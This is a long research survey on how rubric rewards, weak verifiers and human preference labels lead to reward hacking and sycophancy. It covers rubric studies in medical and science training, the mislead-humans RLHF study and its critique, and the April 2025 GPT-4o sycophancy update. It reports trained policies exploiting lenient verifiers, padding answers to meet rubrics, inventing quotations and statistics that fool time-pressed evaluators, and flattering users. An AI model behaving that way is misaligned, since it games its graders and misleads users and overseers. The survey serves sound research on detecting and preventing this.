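In a Scale AI paper presented at ICML 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues used this to separate two sources of error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold standard.

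Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policy's responses to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. The panel's models come from different developers, but OpenAI also made both verifiers.

The first source of error is verifier failure, in which the training verifier credits a criterion that the panel rejects. To track it, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members marked as not met. Criteria that split the panel don't count as errors, so the measure is conservative.

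| Field | Training verifier | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training against the weak verifier helped at first. In medicine, the reward assigned by the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 with the weak verifier and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, they reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier at a similarly growing rate,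 so the problem was not limited to small policies.

The cases where a verifier wrongly gave credit fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, it accepted part of a requirement, such as two signs of bleeding when the criterion called for three. In the second, it credited a statement that the response only implied, and in the third, it accepted a related but different claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions across the three groups.

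Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-8B on rubrics from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini was again the verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the gold-standard scores. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

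These runs don't prove that the verifier's errors caused the decline, but *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers added a known error to a rubric-based reward by giving extra reward for a chosen feature. Ordinary training on medical prompts raised a small policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the policy also received a bonus for praising its own answer, its score ended at 36.1, lower than before training.

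Few developers could afford to run a panel of frontier models throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that needs no other model. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compute how much less probability it assigns to those responses when the rubric is absent. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. It tracked the panel's reward closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak verifiers it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's reward peaked. But the gap only measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't reveal anything that the rubric leaves out.

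### Good marks for worse answers

That omission is the second source of error, which Mahmoud and colleagues call a rubric-design limitation. On 500 prompts, they compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with those from the original model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

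The judges without rubrics also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Each of the three models rated the trained policy higher on completeness and lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Verifier strength mattered here too. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

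The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they checked. About 90% of the total weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the responses went from meeting 27.6% of the presence-based criteria, by weight, to meeting 42.5%, while for absence-based criteria the share slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

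The effect is clearest with disclaimers. Responses went from meeting 25.6% of the safety-disclaimer criteria to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category, but the judges rated them slightly less safe. A rubric writer can list the warnings an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could mislead a patient.

Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation. They did not test it directly by training a second policy on rubrics that give more weight to faults, and they trained only once in each of the four conditions.

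### What the disagreement proves

The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal comes from their instructions rather than from a difference in capability. Calling the second set "rubric-free" slightly obscures this, because those judges had instructions too. They had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, which tend to suffer as an answer gets longer. They were also instructed to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Judges who follow that instruction will often prefer the original model's shorter answers.

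The ratings for factual correctness have a related problem. The scale counted errors, with a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four. A policy that writes three times as much will make more mistakes even if each statement is as reliable as before. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis, in which the number of incorrect claims tended to rise as responses to a prompt met more presence-based criteria (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims did not (−0.01). The lower rating therefore does not show that the policy's statements became less reliable, although a patient may still be worse off with three false statements than with one.

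Yang and colleagues defend their gold standard by arguing that a constant bias would shift its whole curve and could not make it fall while the verifier's score rises. That is correct, but a bias against long answers has a growing effect if training makes the answers longer. They acknowledge that their test cannot rule out errors that change with the policy.

The disagreement therefore shows that the rubrics omitted qualities that the same models look for under another reasonable set of instructions, and that training moved the policy toward answers that are judged differently under the rubrics and those instructions. It does not show which verdict a physician would agree with.

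Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' marks on individual criteria with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 marks in each field. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker verifier. But gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may have been correct. In addition, the responses that the experts marked came from older GPT-4 models, which had not learned to exploit a grader.

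HealthBench offers another partial check because physicians wrote its criteria and gave faults more weight, 22.5% of the total. The conflict was much milder here. On the 718 prompts where both methods produced a majority, judges with the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained policy on 487, and judges without them on 311. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. The policy had improved by the physicians' criteria, although language models still applied those criteria.

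No physicians compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, and other studies give little reason to trust language models to do this instead. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model judges could separate complete medical answers from incomplete ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons in only 24.6% of cases. These results cast doubt on the trained policy's apparent gain in completeness, the only quality that appeared to improve.

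The judges' errors also don't always go in the same direction, so no standard correction could turn a model's rating into a physician's. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a group of language models rated clinical safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which used a different task, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

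The most useful addition would be a blind comparison by physicians, especially on the 304 prompts where a majority of the judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't. Physicians could say whether the extra items helped the patient and whether the false ones could do harm, which a count of errors doesn't measure. Each prompt would need several physicians, because they often disagree. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared pairs of medical answers and agreed unanimously on 55.2% of them, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

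### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

A defender of rubrics could accept all of this but blame how people write them. The medical policy did improve by physicians' criteria, and a single overall score also has gaps, though they are harder to see. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), by Yan, Ji and colleagues, scores from case-specific rubrics correlated with two physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a judge that gave an overall score. The comparison covered only 50 cases and favoured the rubrics, because the physicians marked against the same criteria.

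One way to find better criteria is to take them from people's explanations of their ratings. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and written comments by up to three annotators per response. A language model turned the comments into principles with verdicts, such as "accuracy of information: yes", and had to cite the passage that supported each one. The researchers discarded verdicts of "partially", leaving only yes or no, and kept a principle only if every other annotator of the response had raised a similar one. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that different annotators shared. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of cases.

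The most common principles concerned clarity, accuracy and relevance. The medical policy had declined on two of these. The researchers trained a reward model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it measures one stated quality rather than an unknown mixture of qualities.

They compared it with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same prompts and responses. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the model with principles chose correctly 83.6% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 78.5%. The gain came from the hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. The model with principles scored 80.5% on those pairs and the Bradley-Terry model 64.2%, although the model with principles did slightly worse on the easy pairs. Naming the quality being judged evidently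 made the model less susceptible to style, which was the confound in the example of the hundred pairs.

Part of the advantage came from choosing a suitable principle for each benchmark category. With "accuracy of information" as the only principle, the model still scored 79.6% on the hard pairs. But on JudgeBench, a second benchmark, its score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, close to the Bradley-Terry model's 68.9%.

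Training Qwen3-32B with the reward model that used principles also raised its score on the second version of Arena-Hard from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47.5. This comparison is less controlled, because the model with principles reasoned before giving its verdict and the Bradley-Terry model did not. Language models also judged the results, and the researchers did not track a gold standard during training. The experiment did not test whether the principles resist reward hacking better than the medical rubrics did, though they may well do so.

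### Rubrics that change during training

A policy can find the gaps in a fixed rubric over the course of training, even if the criteria are good at the start. Yang and colleagues made the reward less predictable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the rewards remained comparable. Late in training, ignoring half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science.

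Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could recognise the peak would have gained almost as much by stopping training there. Dropping criteria at random also cannot add a missing one, so the answer recommending aspirin would still not be penalised.

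*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) instead changes the criteria in response to what the policy writes. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the response has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto, which sets the reward of any offending response to zero. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality into a sharper criterion. In one case, a user wanted a sports broadcast script, and the policy returned Python code, which satisfied the criterion that the output be "a script", so the judge added a veto against programming scripts.

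Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps on general requests and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its responses with the reference answers. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100. With two general rules against reward hacking, it began to fall after about step 220. With the changing rubrics, it reached 47% and was still rising at the end.

Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about reward hacking when it had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it did not. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a related system that adds penalties when reports on the policy's behaviour show reward hacking, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

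For the warfarin question, a veto on recommending aspirin would cut the longer answer's reward from 1 to 0, however many other points it earned. The judge would add that veto only if it detected the error, most likely by comparing the answer with a reference answer that warned against aspirin. Li and colleagues didn't test the method on medical training prompts, and they assume that at least one valid reference answer exists. If the reference answer also recommended aspirin, the comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

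## Preferences from people who could not check or liked being agreed with

The medical rubrics left out faults that a careful physician could have noticed, but a person labeling preferences may be unable to notice an answer's faults. An annotator who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it sounds, and a user who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that confirms it. Either can make the label wrong before a reward model is trained on it.

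### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment on annotators who cannot check answers. They trained small policies on two tasks with known answers and asked people to judge responses from before and after training.

The reading task used QuALITY questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, built from Llama-2-7B, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it separately against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on 8,525 arguments judged by people, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

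In the programming task, the policy wrote Python solutions to problems that came with 34 tests on average. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

In the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. All earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which policy had written a response.

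| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column gives the false-positive rate on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, partly because the researchers counted an undecided evaluator as rejecting the answer.

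The evaluators still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's. But the trained policy invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. One of its programs passed all four tests that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policies for true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and people approved far fewer wrong responses than after training with the flawed rewards. The flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore caused the damage.

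### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original paper's code and reran part of the experiment. They found that on the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. They object that the original paper never mentions this, though a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs and the story is not among them.

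A reward model with those inputs can reward plausibility but hardly correctness. If someone rewrote the story to make the other option right, the model's input would stay the same, and so would the reward. The model can learn only how often arguments of a certain kind were right in the training data.

Suppose that 80% of the arguments containing a quotation supported the right answer, and only 40% of those without one. A reward model that predicts correctness from this feature would add ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.4/0.6), or about 1.8, to an argument's score for containing a quotation. That is sensible as long as the quotations are genuine, but the policy can get the same 1.8 by making one up, and a reward model that isn't given the story can't distinguish the two.

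The policy also didn't see most of the story, because the code cut the text short. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked enough information to answer the question, so the policy could usually only guess and then defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy ended up giving a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also revised the reward model's prompt and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about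 50%.

Another run kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the story. However, accuracy did not fall as it had in the original study. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have prevented the fall, so the critics go too far when they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance might also be learning to sound convincing. Only human evaluators could show whether it was, and the critics did not repeat the human part of the study.

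The original paper's first author told the critics that human judges in an earlier study of debate had not seen the whole story either. Those judges had other help, though, including a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the story. The original team also said that they had built in the flaws on purpose, to simulate supervisors who have no time to check a long text, and that reinforcement learning software commonly shortens long inputs. They still call the deception unintended because they never rewarded the policy for deceiving people or prompted it to do so, but they accept that others may define "unintended" differently.

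### What remains of the claim

People did approve more wrong answers after the policy was trained, even though they had the passage in front of them. A policy trained against a reward model that cannot check its answers can therefore learn to persuade in ways that also work on people who are short of time.

The claim that this happened under "a standard RLHF pipeline" is now much weaker. A developer who wanted correct answers about a story would give the story to both the policy and the reward model. In the one setting where the critics did this, training produced correct answers.

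The programming result is less affected, because its weak reward did not depend on a missing document. But the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable code that misled the evaluators. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits. The critics do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

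### The evidence a labeller needs

When preference pairs are collected, both the annotators and the reward model need the evidence that settles the question. If annotators read the whole novel but the reward model receives only the question and the arguments, the labels will be correct, but the reward model can learn only surface features that correlate with them. If the reward model receives the novel but the annotators had only three minutes, it will learn to reward arguments that convince people who don't have time to check them.

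Evidence is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to read it. A 5,000-token passage is nearly 4,000 words long and takes about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators given three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time, even before the reinforcement learning.

The policy needs the evidence too, because training can only reinforce right answers that the policy can find. Supplying it can take a lot of compute. Each rerun with full stories occupied eight large GPUs for about three days, which helps explain why researchers cut texts short.

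A developer can test for missing evidence before training. Someone who has not seen the source material reads the same text the reward model will receive and tries to pick the right answers. If a capable reader with plenty of time does no better than chance, the reward model cannot learn correctness from that text either.

The evidence raters need to check an answer depends on the field. For a medical answer, it may be the patient's record and the current guideline, and for a legal answer, the text of the cited cases. Raters can't settle a conceptual question by consulting a document, so the nearest substitute may be to have expert raters discuss their disagreements.

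### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a labeller who has all the evidence may not want to use it. The clearest case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

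OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The more detailed account came out on 2 May.

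OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

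OpenAI has not published the reward weights, but a modest change in them could have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose a response that agrees with the user scores 1 point lower on the primary reward than one that corrects the user, but 0.6 higher on the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With equal weights, agreement is 0.4 behind. Doubling the weight on the thumbs reward puts it 0.2 ahead. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, this doubling raises the best policy's odds of agreement from about 1/55 of their starting value to 7.4 times that value.

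Before the release, the new version scored well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The ratings came from the same kind of source as the new reward, so a policy trained to collect thumbs-ups should score well on them whether or not its answers have improved. Held-out pairs have the same weakness when they share their confounds with the training pairs.

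The role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is still uncertain. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and has not published a comparison of training with and without the new reward. Memory may also have contributed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that placing a short profile of the user before a question, with no change in training, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average.

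After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That extra weight should help when users soon tire of flattery or when bad advice has visible consequences, but it will not help a user whose mistaken belief is never tested, since that user may stay satisfied indefinitely.

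### Who presses the button

Thumbs ratings are a skewed sample partly because users choose whether to give them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty with less deliberate signals, such as copying a response. A satisfied user may copy nothing, so not copying should not count as a negative label. Some kinds of response also get more feedback than others. People often copy a factual answer to keep it, but seldom copy anything from an open-ended conversation.

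Suppose a model corrects 1,000 users who hold a false belief, and 700 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of the others press thumbs-down, the developer sees 14 positive ratings and 30 negative, or 32% approval. The model agrees with another 1,000 such users, and 800 are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of the others press thumbs-down, the developer sees 40 positive ratings and 10 negative, or 80% approval. Approval in the ratings differs by 48 points, although satisfaction differs by only 10.

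The ratings also apply to single responses. Someone who receives glowing praise for a business plan never sees the critical review that might have been more useful, so their thumbs-up doesn't compare the two. Effects that depend only on the prompt cancel out in a preference pair but not in single ratings. If people sharing good news give more thumbs-ups than people reporting a software fault, a reward model may credit the cheerful tone that is common in replies to good news. The policy could then learn to use the same tone when replying to fault reports.

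Finally, the person who rates the response also wrote the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this makes the bias worse. Raters tend to favour responses that match their own beliefs, and a rater who wrote the prompt is certain to share any misconception it expresses, while an independent rater may not. This is plausible, but they have not tested it.

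### Agreement in preference data

Asking for comparisons instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings removes some of these problems, but people who compare two responses may still prefer the one that agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better written. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these features.

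Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response was preferred. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The whole regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

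Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated a sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

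These workers did not hold the misconceptions, and the researchers did not let them look anything up, so their mistakes are more like those of the hurried readers than those of a user who enjoys being agreed with. The sycophantic responses also had an advantage, because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. They were testing whether people can resist very persuasive falsehoods, which ordinary preference pairs rarely contain.

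Such studies are further complicated because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response supported it. They did this for HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

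| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is modest, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. But if most users' claims are valid, the better response in most pairs will also be the one that agrees with the user. Agreement is then confounded with quality, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even if every label is correct.

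The figure of +23.4 is more troubling because it comes from claims that the grader considered invalid. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on responses to their own prompts, so the figure fits the conjecture about raters who wrote the prompt. But the collections differ in many other ways, including their prompts and the models that wrote the responses, and the gap across all claims was larger in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these labels, so they could not measure how the gaps affect a policy.

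### From the labels to the policy

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how such a bias would reach the policy. When the user has stated a false belief, the only pairs that affect the relative reward of agreement are those with one agreeing and one correcting response. If a Bradley-Terry reward model fits the annotators' preferences perfectly, the average reward advantage of agreement is the average of

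ln(P / (1 − P))

over those pairs, where P is the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing response.

This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 58% of annotators prefer agreement in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 2% do in the remaining tenth. Agreement wins 52% of all comparisons, but the average is 0.9 × 0.32 − 0.1 × 3.89, or about −0.10, so the reward favours correction. A few pairs in which annotators know that the user is wrong can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, which is another reason to give annotators the evidence.

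Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor sycophantic responses, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling selected sycophantic responses more often as n grew, and on the others it selected them less often.

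The effect also depends on how often the policy agrees at the start. In the earlier example, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 7.4. A policy that initially agreed with a false claim half the time would then agree 88% of the time, but one that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%. The danger is greatest where the policy is unsure of the answer, and annotators are often unsure about the same questions.

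Replacing human raters with a language model and a set of written rules may not remove the bias, because the rules can contain it too. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods. But in another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

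They then trained a small Llama model with a judge that applied these rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the resulting models agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of the test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, and the researchers had selected 20 values likely to produce one. With values chosen at random, the difference was sometimes reversed.

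### How much preference training contributes

Preference labels may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The three benchmarks tested whether models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and validated the user in personal matters. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

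Checking answers against a key did not prevent sycophancy either. OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions increased most, by 11.7 points, in a later training stage that used verifiable rewards.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. They found that the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before any fine-tuning and present in every checkpoint after it. This conflicts with the high rates that Yang and colleagues measured in models without fine-tuning, though the output of such models is often malformed and hard to score. The result also suggests that fine-tuning on example responses can introduce this tendency without any preference pairs.

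These findings do not rule out preference labels as a source of sycophancy. In all three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, the preferred responses were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. Many of the example responses also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so a new model could pick up a bias in human labels by imitating those responses. Unlike GPT-4o, none of the three families was trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from its own users.

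If the source is hard to remove, a developer can try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a response agrees with a false claim, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The penalty also requires someone to know which claims are false. When a client gives a one-sided account of a contract and asks whether the other party broke it, nobody can tell a sycophantic answer from a correct one without reading the contract.

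## Collecting expert ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments

An annotator asked which of two essays on utilitarianism reaches the right conclusion would mostly report a personal view, because no source can settle the question. Cooper and colleagues therefore had experts rate individual objections to a text. Their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), is the most thorough attempt so far to obtain trustworthy labels on conceptual questions. Its topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI.

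### Why rate arguments

The project is based on the claim that people can evaluate arguments about conceptual topics more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can evaluate conclusions, especially when they see the claims and considerations an argument responds to. It also relies on the claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions.

Suppose someone defends utilitarianism. One critic replies that our reactions to trolley problems depend on more than consequences, and another that the theory struggles with infinite utilities. A reader who doesn't know whether utilitarianism is true can still see that the trolley objection is more central to the theory, though it will always rely on intuition, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute but matters less. The reader can also see that a critic adds little by repeating counterintuitive results the defender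 has already discussed.

Cooper and colleagues admit that the first claim is hard to justify theoretically. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, although both sides often agree on which arguments are important. But that history casts doubt on the second claim. If generations of philosophers have evaluated arguments carefully and still disagree about free will, good ratings of arguments may not bring anyone much closer to the answer. The researchers support the second claim only by observing that people usually consider arguments before reaching a conclusion.

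### Positions, critiques and seven ratings

Each item in LMCA pairs a position, which is any text that makes a claim or an argument, with a critique that tries to refute it. Raters give the critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
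| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to its arguments |
| Single issue | Whether it concentrates on one problem |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength can be interpreted roughly in terms of probability. Suppose a position gives X and Y independent 50% chances of being true, and either one would establish the conclusion, Z. Then Z has a 75% chance. If X were false, Z's chance would drop to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. The product of the two, 1/6, is the share of the belief in Z that the critique removes. With X reduced to 25%, Z falls to 62.5%, which is one sixth below 75%.

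Raters often can't tell how to divide credit between centrality and strength. One critique of approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, is that it can force voters to think strategically. One rater gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same, 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product.

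To set the overall score, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Several rules in the rubric block easy ways to score well. An appeal to authority adds no strength, so a critique of an argument for dualism gains nothing by pointing out that most philosophers reject dualism. A general complaint that the position doesn't justify its claims normally earns zero. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible interpretation under which the critique does worst, so a critic can't score well by attacking the most convenient reading.

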